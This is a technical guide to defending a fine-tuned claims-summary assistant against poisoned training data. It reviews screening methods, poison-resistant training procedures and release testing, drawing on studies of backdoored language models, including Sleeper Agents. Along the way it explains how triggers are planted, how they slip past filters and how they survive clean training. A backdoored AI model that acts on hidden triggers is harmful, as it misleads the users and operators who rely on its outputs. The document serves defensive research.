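Many developers use models or simple rules to score the quality of their data and keep the best examples. This is a poor substitute for a security check, because a fluent, well-organised summary can still recommend the wrong firm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, found that quality-based selection removed many openly harmful examples, but some of the high-scoring examples it kept still weakened a model's safety behaviour. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that data-curation filters barely distinguished several published collections of poisoned examples from their clean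 counterparts.

A trusted model can rewrite all the responses instead of judging them, so the insurer doesn't have to know which ones are poisoned. Rewriting can remove odd strings and unusual phrasing, but a model that faithfully preserves a summary's meaning will also preserve its recommendation of a repair firm.

The insurer could go further and have the model summarise each letter without seeing the worker's version. This would remove everything the worker wrote in the response, but it would also throw away the human work the insurer paid for, and the assistant would pick up the other model's habits and mistakes. This approach makes most sense for the sources the insurer trusts least, such as the 2,000 public examples.

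### Outliers among embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model calculates from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so related examples are close together when the lists are plotted as points. Outlier detection looks for points, or groups of points, that are far from the rest. It can detect poisoned examples that share an unusual subject or style, even if no single word is suspicious. A small embedding model can process 20,000 short texts quickly on ordinary hardware.

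Activation clustering is an early version of this idea for classifiers. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) proposes training a network on the untrusted data, recording its last hidden layer's activity for every example, and splitting the examples with each label into two groups. Poisoned examples should produce different activity from honest ones with the same label, because the network is responding to the trigger.

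*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means, the usual clustering method, makes two groups whether or not there is any poison. Someone then has to decide from the size and contents of the groups whether one is suspicious. The survey adds that subtle triggers may barely separate the groups. Claims summaries have no labels, so the insurer would have to group them by something else, such as the subject of the letter.

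Spectral signatures, another method from 2018, looks for a direction instead of a group. It subtracts the average from every embedding and finds the direction v in which the points vary most. Each example gets the score

score = ((embedding − average) · v)²

and the developer removes the examples with the highest scores. The method assumes that the poison shifts its examples far enough in a shared direction to cause much of the variation.

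When the poison fraction is small, the main direction of variation in the data is unlikely to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. If a fraction p of the examples is shifted by a distance d, the shift adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. At p = 10%, the shift has to be about 3.3 times the normal spread of the data to match the variance of the clean examples. At the 0.5% in the insurer's dataset, it has to be about 14 times the spread. The main direction in the insurer's data would more probably separate examples about burst pipes from examples about stolen bicycles. Checking each subject separately would remove the variation between subjects, but it would not raise the poison fraction within a subject unless the attacker had concentrated on that subject.

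Screening has performed poorly in tests on crowdsourced data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested three anomaly detectors, in nine set-ups overall, on data with 100 poisoned examples. Five set-ups found none of them and the best found 39%, while a language-model judge found 4%.

### How GradSentry scores a gradient

Unlike text and embeddings, which describe an example's content, a gradient describes how the example would change the model. It gives a direction and rate for each weight, which the training software uses to decide how to change that weight. To screen examples, the developer calculates the gradient of one at a time without changing the weights.

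Loss is simpler to measure, and Wan and colleagues suggested removing examples whose loss stays high during training. But in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half at random.

An example's gradient contains far more information than its loss. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) introduces GraCeFul, which converts each example's gradient to the frequency domain, clusters the examples and discards the smaller cluster. The method relies on poisoned examples being a minority, and if there are none, it discards honest examples.

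*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example separately instead of using clusters. It uses only the gradient of the output layer, the final matrix of weights, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers expected the clearest signs of poison in this gradient because an attacker wants to change the model's output. To save time, they keep one eighth of the gradient's rows and one eighth of its columns.

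They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard technique that writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each a single direction of change. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the strength of each pattern. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, calculates each one's share of the total and measures how evenly the strength is spread:

p_j = σ_j / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

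H is the normalised spectral entropy. It is 0 if one pattern has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With only four patterns, for example, shares of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% would give an entropy of 0.51.

Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because their gradients spread over more directions. A poisoned example must preserve normal behaviour on the task and also connect the trigger to the attacker's response. A clean example mostly strengthens patterns that the base model already has, so its gradient concentrates in a few directions.

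The software chooses a threshold from the scores of the whole dataset. If the distribution of scores has two peaks, it sets the threshold at the lowest point between them and flags every example that scores above it. If there is no clear second peak, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

### GradSentry's results

The researchers tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, ranging from rare tokens to a biblical writing style. They normally poisoned 10% of the data. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. After GradSentry removed the flagged examples, the success rate was zero for all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger.

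| Dataset | Training examples | Poisoned examples found | Share of flagged examples that were poisoned | Examples wrongly flagged in a clean dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 3,401 | 100% | 54–58% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 5,000 | 100% | 99.6–99.8% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 5,000 | 100% | 99.2–99.4% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 5,000 | 100% | 95% | 0.6% |

The fourth column is calculated from the paper's F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. On WebQA, GradSentry's scores for clean and poisoned examples overlapped, so it caught all the poisoned examples only by also flagging many clean ones.

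GradSentry compared well with older methods. On clean data, it kept 97% of examples on average across the four datasets, while GraCeFul kept 79% and CUBE, which clusters the model's internal representations, kept 73%. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples in WebQA and discarded 48% of the examples in a clean version of that dataset. Neither GraCeFul nor CUBE worked well once more than half of the data was poisoned, whereas GradSentry found all the poisoned examples at every fraction from 1% to 90%.

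GradSentry took between 20 and 50 milliseconds per example on an Nvidia H800, a data-centre processor, so the insurer's 20,000 examples would take between 7 and 17 minutes, although longer texts could take more time. The need for the model's weights is a bigger obstacle than the running time, because a customer of a hosted service can't calculate gradients for a model it can't download.

Zhao and colleagues also report perfect detection with full fine-tuning. This adds little, since GradSentry calculates its scores before training and the detection figures are identical to those for LoRA. Their tests on six other models are more informative, because poisoned examples scored higher than clean ones in every model. The best threshold varied from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B to about 0.80 for Vicuna, so the fixed fallback of 0.7 won't suit every model. The insurer might well have to rely on that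 fallback, because 100 poisoned examples among 20,000 may be too few to form a visible hump in the scores.

The choice of layer matters too. On many inner layers, the automatic threshold also caught 100% of the poisoned examples, but only because it flagged nearly every example.

All the main attacks ended the response with the same invitation to click a link, which limits what the insurer can conclude from the perfect detection rates. Answers in these datasets are typically a few words long, so the invitation makes a poisoned response much longer than an honest one. Length alone can raise the score, because if the loss covers only the response, a three-token answer produces at most three non-zero singular values and its entropy can't exceed 0.40. Some of GradSentry's success may therefore come from detecting long responses. Claims summaries are all long enough to produce many non-zero singular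 values, and a poisoned one could differ from an honest one by only a firm's name.

The researchers also tested attacks designed with knowledge of GradSentry. It caught them all, but the researchers claim robustness only to the attacks they tried.

### A structural check for hardware code

Software can analyse the structure of some responses, such as register-transfer-level code, which engineers use to specify how data moves between the parts of a computer chip. A poisoned example can pair an ordinary request with code that contains a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for such examples.

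SafeTune converts each piece of code into a data-flow graph, which shows how the circuit's signals depend on one another. A neural network trained on known Trojans then estimates how likely the graph is to contain one, and SafeTune rejects examples that score above a threshold. A second model scores the request for suspicious wording, and SafeTune keeps the least risky of several paraphrases. Neither step needs to simulate the circuit or compare it with a trusted version.

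The filter did little to stop the attacks. After fine-tuning on filtered data, the attack success rate fell from 94% to 91% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and from 96% to 94% for CodeLlama-13B. It fell much further, to 33% and 37%, when the researchers also had another model reword users' requests after deployment. Filtering barely changed the models' scores on ordinary chip-design problems. The weak protection is disappointing because conditions seem to have favoured the filter. The researchers generated their Trojan examples from just 70 originals, so the filter had probably trained on examples very similar to those it had to find.

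The insurer can use a simpler check. A summary should contain only facts from its letter, so a script can verify that every company name, amount and date in the summary appears in the letter. A summary that recommended a repair firm the customer never mentioned would fail, whatever the trigger was. Unlike SafeTune, which looks for resemblance to known attacks, this check looks for the behaviour the attacker wants. It would wrongly flag a summary if the worker had correctly turned "last Tuesday" into a date, and it would miss a worker who promoted a firm the customer had named.

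### Why most flagged examples are honest

Poisoned examples are rare, so even a good check flags mostly honest ones. Suppose that 100 of the 20,000 examples are poisoned, and that a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

poisoned examples flagged = 90% of 100 = 90

clean examples flagged = 5% of 19,900 = 995

The check flags 1,085 examples, of which 8.3% are poisoned. Another 10 poisoned examples stay in the dataset unflagged.

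These assumed rates are close to those of a recent filter. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 98.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.4% across 19 poisoned collections of images and captions. At those rates, 8.4% of the examples flagged in the insurer's dataset would be poisoned. The better detection rate hardly changes this share because false alarms still outnumber correctly flagged examples by more than ten to one.

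Reducing false alarms helps far more. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, nearly half of the flagged examples would be poisoned. GradSentry's false-alarm rate varied greatly between datasets. If it found all 100 poisoned examples, the insurer would also have about 12 false alarms at the rate measured on FreebaseQA, or about 2,100 at the rate measured on WebQA.

The insurer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own data. It can run each check on a few hundred examples that trusted staff have written and reviewed, and count every flagged example as a false alarm. It can't measure the detection rate this way, because it has no sample of the attacker's poisoned examples.

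### Deleting, reviewing or replacing

The table lists the insurer's options for the 1,085 flagged examples. The times are estimates, assuming one minute to review an example and ten minutes to write a new summary.

| Action | Honest examples lost | Poisoned examples left | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them all | 995 | 10 | Almost none |
| Review them and delete the bad ones | Few | 10, plus any the reviewer misses | 18 hours |
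| Replace every flagged summary | None, but staff rewrite 995 honest summaries | 10 | 181 hours |

Deleting flagged examples takes little work, and losing 5% of the data may not affect the assistant much. But checks tend to flag unusual examples, so false alarms are unevenly distributed. Deletion could remove most of the letters about damaged boats, or most of those from customers who write in an unusual style. It could also remove legitimate examples on the poisoned topic, which would have weakened the poison.

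Reviewing flagged examples is a better use of staff time than reading examples at random, since about one in 12 flagged examples is poisoned, compared with one in 200 in the whole dataset. The reviewer still has to recognise a poisoned example, and may grow careless after reading many honest summaries.

Replacement takes the longest but has an advantage when the trigger is in the letter. Suppose the worker's 100 letters all contain a phrase that appears nowhere else. If the insurer deletes the 90 flagged examples, all 10 remaining examples with the phrase are poisoned. If staff instead write honest summaries of those 90 letters, only a tenth of the examples with the phrase are poisoned. Yan and colleagues' experiments suggest that honest examples containing the trigger would weaken its effect considerably.

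A more efficient approach is to use the provenance records to count the flags for each worker. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest worker with 100 examples would get about 5 flags. A worker who had poisoned all 100 would get about 90, and one who had poisoned only 10 would get 13 or 14 on average. If false alarms were random, an honest worker would get 14 or more only about once in 2,000 cases.

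An honest worker may get many flags because of an unusual style or a batch of difficult letters, so a high count is a reason to investigate, not proof of poisoning. The insurer can use the counts to decide whose 100 examples to read in full, including those that the check didn't flag. If all the poison came from that worker, the 10 poisoned examples that the check missed will be among them. A check that is too weak to identify individual poisoned examples may therefore still identify the person who wrote them. This works less well if the attacker spreads the poison over many accounts.

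### Batches that seem harmless on their own

Some poisoned examples may resemble honest data so closely that no check on the text can separate them. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 data-level defences, including some they designed with full knowledge of the attack, and none reliably stopped it.

Fine-tuning a trial model on the vendor's delivery alone can also miss poison, because clean data added later can strengthen some kinds of it. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the poisoned examples taught a model to cheat on its tasks under a particular system prompt. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, close to the original model's 4.3%. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of a dataset of the same size, the rate was 15.7%.

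Ordinary data from elsewhere can produce some of this effect. The rate was still 9.7% when the researchers replaced the matching clean examples with a common set of general instructions, and 6.0% when they used maths problems instead. The insurer should therefore test a new batch together with the data it will train on, and repeat the test if it later adds another source.

Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that reveal an example's source before mixing the data. For instance, the vendor's prompts might all start with the same heading, while the staff's have none. If the insurer gives all 20,000 prompts the same layout, the model can't use the heading to tell the vendor's examples from the staff's. The researchers haven't tested this measure, and it won't remove a trigger that a worker has hidden in the letter itself, but a script can apply it in minutes.

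## Training choices that weaken or remove poison

Screening will probably leave some poisoned examples among the insurer's 20,000. How much the assistant learns from them depends partly on how the insurer trains it, which the dishonest worker doesn't control. The insurer can adjust settings it has to choose anyway, use a training procedure designed to resist poison, or train the finished model further on trusted data.

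### Epochs, learning rate and the order of examples

Each additional epoch trains the model on the poisoned examples again. Over three epochs, the assistant would be trained on each of the worker's 100 examples three times. Using fewer epochs should weaken their effect, but one can be enough to plant a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues showed with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The evidence for lowering the learning rate is better. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning GPT-3.5-turbo took more examples at lower rates, and the same held for Llama. But a low rate also slows learning from clean data. The insurer could hold back a few hundred staff summaries, try several settings, and choose the lowest rate and the fewest epochs that still give good results on them.

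The order of the examples also matters. Poison worked best when the researchers shuffled it in at random. When they put it all at the start of fine-tuning, the ordinary examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. In one comparison, however, 20 poisoned examples left a backdoor if they came first but not if they came last, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. A hundred poisoned examples at the end worked well with a constant learning rate, but not with one that fell steadily during training.

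The insurer could therefore train on the vendor's and the public examples first and on its staff's 12,000 last. It would lose little by doing so, because the staff summaries teach the same task. However, the evidence for this defence comes from a different backdoor, and the order would not protect against a dishonest employee.

Batching examples by contributor might also help. In pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained a high share of them. They suspect that an attack needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples. With a batch size of 128, random shuffling would spread the worker's 100 examples over about 74 of the 156 batches in an epoch, whereas grouping would confine them to one. They did not test grouping as a defence, and it could make training less stable.

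### Whether a low LoRA rank keeps backdoors out

LoRA trains so few parameters that a backdoor might seem impossible to learn. The researchers who devised ProAttack, an attack on text classifiers that uses the prompt as the trigger, have claimed that low-rank LoRA makes a model much worse at learning backdoors.

Experiments on models that write free text are less reassuring. Clarke and colleagues used LoRA in nearly all the runs in which Qwen3-8B learned to answer Michael in German, and Sun and colleagues used it to poison all 12 of their models. LoRA also failed to protect models against openly harmful training data. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on such data, and the share of harmful prompts that Qwen-3.5-4B answered harmfully rose from 35.0% to 54.6%. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues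 (2026) used a much higher rank of 256 and measured an attack success rate of 76.3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

A little algebra shows why a low rank can't rule out a backdoor. At rank 1, LoRA adds to a weight matrix W the product of a column b and a row a. For an input x, the layer then computes

(W + ba)x = Wx + (a · x)b

If a responds to one feature of the input, such as a trigger phrase, then a · x is large when the phrase is present and close to zero otherwise, so the layer adds b to its output only when the trigger is present. If b pushes the model towards something it can already do, such as writing German, a rank of one is enough in principle, because the rank limits how many independent changes a layer can make and a simple backdoor may need only one.

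The conflicting results could have several causes. ProAttack keeps the correct label on every poisoned example, so a classifier can get the answer right from the text alone and gains less from learning the trigger. When a worker adds a firm's name to a summary, the model can't predict the name from the letter, so any trigger becomes more useful. Differences in learning rate also complicate comparisons, as they did between LoRA and full fine-tuning in PoisonForge.

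The insurer can measure the effect of rank on its own task. It could add a made-up word to 100 letters and a harmless closing phrase to their summaries, train trial models at ranks 4, 8 and 32 with all other settings fixed, and see which models learn to add the phrase when the word appears. If all three do, a low rank offers little protection. If only the higher-rank models do, a lower rank helps against that trigger but perhaps not against another. The insurer should delete the trial models afterwards.

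### MB-Defense: planting triggers in order to remove them

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes a redesigned fine-tuning procedure called MB-Defense, in which the developer plants several backdoors of its own and then removes them. The attacker's unknown backdoor is meant to become entangled with the developer's and disappear along with them.

The developer invents four triggers, each a meaningless pair of letters, and gives each a fixed string of random words as its response. For each trigger, the developer takes a different 1% of the training examples, inserts the trigger and replaces the original response with the fixed string. For the insurer, that would be 200 examples per trigger and 800 in all. The developer then fine-tunes as usual, and the model learns the four known backdoors along with any that an attacker has hidden in the data.

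For the second stage, the developer takes 128 examples that it has checked by hand and makes copies that contain the triggers. It then trains the model further with this loss:

loss = CE(x, y) − λ log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d))

CE(x, y) is the ordinary loss on a clean prompt x and its correct response y. The prompt x_d is x with a trigger added, and y_d is the string of random words. π is the probability the model gives a response, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If the model strongly prefers the random words, the ratio is close to zero and the penalty is λ × 0.69. As the model comes to prefer the correct response despite the trigger, the penalty shrinks towards zero. Kim and Lee set λ to 0.1.

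MB-Defense was tested on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, against attacks that used four kinds of trigger to make the model insult the user or refuse to answer. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 7% and 96% of the time. With MB-Defense, they succeeded at most 3.7% of the time. The method also worked on Llama-2-7B when the trigger was an ordinary phrase at the start of the request.

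MB-Defense made some models less useful. Qwen3-8B answered 90.4% of the test instructions correctly after training on clean data, but only 76.6% to 88.9% after poisoning and MB-Defense. The poison caused part of that drop. Someone who applied the defence as a precaution to data that turned out to be clean might still see the rest of it.

The evidence that the backdoors merge is mixed. Kim and Lee measured how each trigger shifts the model's internal activity and found far more overlap between the attacker's and the developer's triggers than between random directions. But some harmless changes to the prompt produced a similar overlap. In one case, replacing the attacker's rare word with another meaningless string gave slightly more overlap than the developer's triggers did (46.5% against 42.6%), so the model may partly be reacting to strange text in general.

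MB-Defense can also backfire. With six planted triggers instead of four, a rare-word attack on Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 7.3% without any defence. Kim and Lee think the model had learned a rule that anything odd in a prompt calls for an odd response. Using normal sentences instead of random words also failed, leaving some attack success rates around 80% and reducing the quality of ordinary answers.

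All these tests of the defence used a poison fraction of 20%, forty times the dishonest worker's. A weaker backdoor might be easier to remove, but it might also fail to merge with the planted ones. Before relying on the method, the insurer would have to test it at its own poison fraction and check that all four of its triggers had stopped working.

### Dual-Reference SFT: weighing each token

An and colleagues' Dual-Reference SFT mainly addresses a different problem, in which the training data teaches a model to comply with openly harmful requests. The method reduces the influence of individual harmful tokens, so a developer can keep the useful parts of an example.

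The method compares a safe and an unsafe reference model. The safe one is the original model, trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer makes the unsafe one by fine-tuning a copy on 2,500 harmful answers. Both models then assign a probability to every token of every response in the training data. If the unsafe model assigns a token a much higher probability than the safe one does, the token is probably part of a harmful answer.

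The loss for one token is

loss = −(1/β) log σ(β(r_p − η r_n))

Here r_p is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the model in training to its probability under the safe model. The term r_n is the same, but with the unsafe model in place of the safe one. η is −1 when the safe model gives the token at least as high a probability as the unsafe model does, and it rises towards 1 as the safe model's probability falls below the unsafe model's.

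The researchers set β to 0.001. With so small a value, the method is almost equivalent to multiplying the token's ordinary training update by

weight = the smaller of 1 and 2p / (p + u)

where p is the safe model's probability and u the unsafe model's. If both give the token 10%, the weight is 1 and training proceeds normally. If the safe model gives it 1% and the unsafe one 9%, the weight is 0.2. At 0.1% and 9.9% it is 0.02, and the model learns almost nothing from that token.

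On openly harmful training data, the method reduced the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 87.8% to 2.1% on one set of test requests and from 62.5% to 14.3% on another. It worked less reliably when harmful content was part of otherwise useful examples. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then fell from 81.2% to 33.3%. In the worst case, with Gemma-3-4B-IT, it fell only from 90.0% to 75.4%. Scores on the ordinary task usually changed by a few points at most.

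An and colleagues also tested Dual-Reference SFT against a backdoor triggered by questions from the ordinary task. It cut the backdoor's success rate from 85.5% to 26.3% in Llama and from 91.2% to 19.6% in Gemma. The reductions were smaller with a second set of harmful examples. The triggered behaviour was still openly harmful, so the two reference models could detect it.

The comparison with older defences depends on whether training includes a short warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises. With a warm-up, the attack success rate under Lisa, a competing method, fell from 60.9% to 17.8%. (The paper's text describes the opposite effect from its table, but the table agrees with the main results.) The researchers left the warm-up out of most experiments, so part of their method's advantage comes from that choice.

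A summary that recommends a repair firm doesn't contain the kind of harm the unsafe model has learned. Both reference models would probably give the firm's name about the same probability, so its weight would be 1 and the assistant would learn it as usual. An and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the unsafe model having seen the relevant kind of harm.

The insurer could try to adapt the method by making its own bad reference model. It would write several hundred summaries that break its rules, for instance by recommending firms the customer never mentioned, and fine-tune a copy of the base model on them. In the researchers' tests, 500 harmful examples worked nearly as well as 2,500, but 250 were clearly worse. The paper doesn't show that this would carry over to recommendations, and it could only help against behaviours the insurer had anticipated.

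### Chance-constrained fine-tuning: limiting the worst cases

Developers often try to preserve a model's safe behaviour by adding safety examples to training and limiting the average rise in loss on them. Entesari and Fazlyab point out that an average can hide serious failures. If the loss rises by 1 on 10 of 100 safety examples and stays the same on the rest, the average rise is only 0.1, although the model has become much worse on those 10.

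They limit the share of bad cases instead. Let Δ be the rise in the loss on one safety example since the start of fine-tuning. The requirement is

share of safety examples with Δ > τ ≤ α

In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples.

Training can't use this share directly, because a count doesn't tell the software which way to move the weights. The researchers replace it with a score for each example:

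score = the larger of 0 and 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1)

The score is at least 1 whenever Δ exceeds 0.1. If the average score is no more than 0.05, the requirement must therefore hold.

With these numbers, the score simplifies to 10Δ for examples that have got worse and 0 for the rest. The method as tested therefore limits the average rise, with improvements counted as zero, to 0.005. This limit is very strict, and it avoids the weakness of an ordinary average, in which gains on easy examples can make up for losses on hard ones.

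At each step, the software first works out the ordinary update to the weights. If that update would break the limit, the software adds the smallest correction that avoids this:

update direction = −∇L − λ∇g

∇L is the gradient of the ordinary loss, and ∇g is the gradient of the average safety score. The software recalculates λ for each update and sets it to zero when the ordinary update already satisfies the limit. It estimates both gradients from small batches, so the limit holds only approximately.

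The researchers first trained three models on 5,000 safe examples and then fine-tuned them on 1,000 task examples, half of them openly harmful. When the task was to classify film reviews, their method kept Qwen-3.5-4B's rate of harmful answers at 34.0%, about the same as before it was trained on the harmful data. The rate hardly changed as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50%. Accuracy on the task was 95.7%, compared with 97.3% without the defence.

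The constraint made mathematics harder to learn. Qwen-3.5-4B solved 26.7% of the test problems with it, compared with 63.3% after undefended training. The constraint also reduced the share of harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully, from 63.7% to 36.0%.

The method preserves whatever level of safety the model has when constrained training begins. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts rose from 55.3% to 78.6% during the initial training on supposedly safe examples, and it was still 77.6% after constrained training on the film reviews.

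The limit can protect only the behaviour that the insurer's safety examples cover. If the worker uses a secret phrase as a trigger, none of those examples will contain it, and the assistant could learn the backdoor without raising the losses that the software monitors. The method is better suited to a slant without a trigger. The insurer could train a model on staff data alone, then add the vendor's data with the limit in place, using several thousand trusted summaries as the safety examples. A push towards recommending a firm in all water-damage summaries should then raise the loss on the trusted summaries and run into the limit. The researchers did not test this use.

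| | MB-Defense | Dual-Reference SFT | Chance-constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional data | 128 hand-checked examples and four invented triggers | 2,500 openly harmful examples | 5,000 examples of safe behaviour |
| Additional computing | Under an hour on four A100 processors, on top of 5 to 8 hours of fine-tuning | About two minutes on four H200 processors, for a dataset of about 8,000 examples | Roughly double the time for each training step |
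| Poison in the main tests | Backdoors that produced insults or refusals | Openly harmful answers, with and without a trigger | Openly harmful answers |
| Knowledge of the attack | None, in the tests | The kind of harm | The behaviour to preserve |

Of the three, only MB-Defense addresses the insurer's main worry, a hidden trigger for a behaviour nobody has predicted. It is also the only one that can make things worse if the developer chooses its settings badly.

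### Whether later training on clean data removes a backdoor

It would be much simpler for the insurer to fine-tune the finished assistant further on a small set of trusted summaries and hope that this removes the effects of the poison.

As a comparison for MB-Defense, Kim and Lee trained poisoned models for five more epochs on 128 clean examples. The table gives the attack success rates for the backdoor that made models insult the user.

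| Trigger | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| A fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 69.3% |
| A particular sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 87.6% | 79.8% |
| The writing style of GPT-4o | 83.5% | 1.8% | 60.6% | 7.3% |

Only the backdoor triggered by a writing style nearly disappeared, and that depended on the behaviour it caused. When the same trigger made Llama-2-7B refuse to answer, the refusal rate fell only from 87.0% to 50.5%. The clean examples didn't contain the trigger, and 128 examples allow few training steps.

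Much longer training on clean data can nearly eliminate the effect of poison. Souly and colleagues poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning, then continued training on clean examples. After about 100,000 clean examples, five times the insurer's whole dataset, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Backdoors faded more slowly in their continued-pretraining runs. The team taught Pythia-6.9B, an open model, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then trained it on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, or about 1.7 million passages at 1,024 per step. The backdoor's success rate started near 100% in every version and declined only gradually, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been distributed. In one run, clean training also quickly stopped phrases that merely resembled the trigger from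 setting off the backdoor, so a tester would have been less likely to set it off by accident.

Clean training was far more efficient when it directly contradicted the bad behaviour. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German backdoor and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples removed the behaviour almost completely. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but the researchers knew what the backdoor did. The insurer could do the same only if it already suspected a bias towards repair firms. It could then train on a few hundred letters that invite a recommendation, each paired with a summary that makes none.

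Earlier studies differ on how long backdoors last. According to Souly and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) reported backdoors that survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering, and found supervised fine-tuning to be the most effective remedy. Souly and colleagues removed backdoors from a small model and weakened them in a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned. OpenAI probably used a method such as LoRA, which may have confined the backdoor to relatively few weights.

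The insurer can't treat a round of clean training as proof that the assistant is safe. If it has the original weights, it could also try combining them with the fine-tuned ones. Fine-mixing, another method Kim and Lee used for comparison, replaces a random half of the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean model and then trains briefly on clean data. It cut the success rate of the insulting backdoor in Qwen3-8B from 82.1% to 2.3% when the trigger was a fixed sentence, but the rate was still 59.6% when the trigger was a sentence structure. Mixing therefore works better than brief clean training alone, but it isn't dependable either.

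### What a customer of a hosted service can change

A customer of a hosted service usually can't change the loss or see gradients, so it can't use Dual-Reference SFT or chance-constrained fine-tuning. With MB-Defense, the customer could add planted triggers to its data but couldn't use the special loss that removes them, which might leave extra backdoors in its model.

The ordinary settings are more useful. Souly and colleagues could set the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier through OpenAI's service. A customer can't calculate a safe multiplier, but can run several small jobs, measure the results on trusted examples, and choose the lowest value at which the model still learns the task.

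A service that can continue training a fine-tuned model also lets the customer control the order of the data. Souly and colleagues used this feature to retrain their poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models. On such a service, the insurer could run one job on the vendor's and public examples and a second on the staff's examples. It should keep the model from each job and compare how often the two recommend a repair firm. A difference would suggest which examples the behaviour came from.

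## Testing the fine-tuned model before release

Some poisoned summaries may have got past the insurer's screening and into the finished assistant's training data. Ordinary tests measure how well a model handles typical input, which doesn't activate a well-made backdoor. To find one, the insurer has to compare the assistant with other models and choose test letters deliberately.

### Why good scores say little about a backdoor

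In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared a few hundred backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with models fine-tuned on clean data. On average, the two groups had about the same accuracy on three standard benchmarks of reasoning and common sense. Most of the models with a one-word trigger never showed the backdoor without it. Only scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, changed noticeably, by anything from −7.5 to +10 points. A change like that is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show what the model has learned.

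A test on the insurer's own letters is more relevant. Suppose that it collects 3,000 letters that were not in the training data, and that none of the assistant's summaries recommends a repair firm. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^3000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

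The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For n tests without a failure, this upper bound is approximately 3/n. The tests must use 3,000 separate letters, not 30 summaries each of 100 letters. The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every failure. If the checker misses one failure in five, the bound rises to about 0.125%.

The bound applies only to letters like those in the test. If a trigger occurs in one letter in 100,000, the chance that 3,000 random letters contain it even once is

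1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^3000 ≈ 3%

A 95% chance would take about 300,000 letters. The trigger's rarity doesn't protect the insurer, because an attacker can send a letter containing it at any time.

The same arithmetic applies to each subject. If 300 of the 3,000 letters are about water damage, a clean result on those letters bounds the failure rate for that subject at about 1%. For a subject with 30 letters, the bound is about 10%.

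### A test procedure for the claims assistant

The insurer should start by giving the assistant and its base model the same letters and instructions. The base model was not trained on the contributors' data, so its responses show which behaviours were present before fine-tuning. Any difference comes from fine-tuning, but most differences will be harmless, such as the house style the insurer wanted.

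It should then test each subject separately, using a few hundred letters for each if it has that many. Sensitive topics need their own test sets. For a claims assistant, these are topics where somebody could profit from a slanted summary, such as repair firms, hire cars, solicitors, the size of a settlement and referrals to the fraud team. The script that screened the training summaries for company names that don't appear in the letter can check these summaries too, and a person can read the rest.

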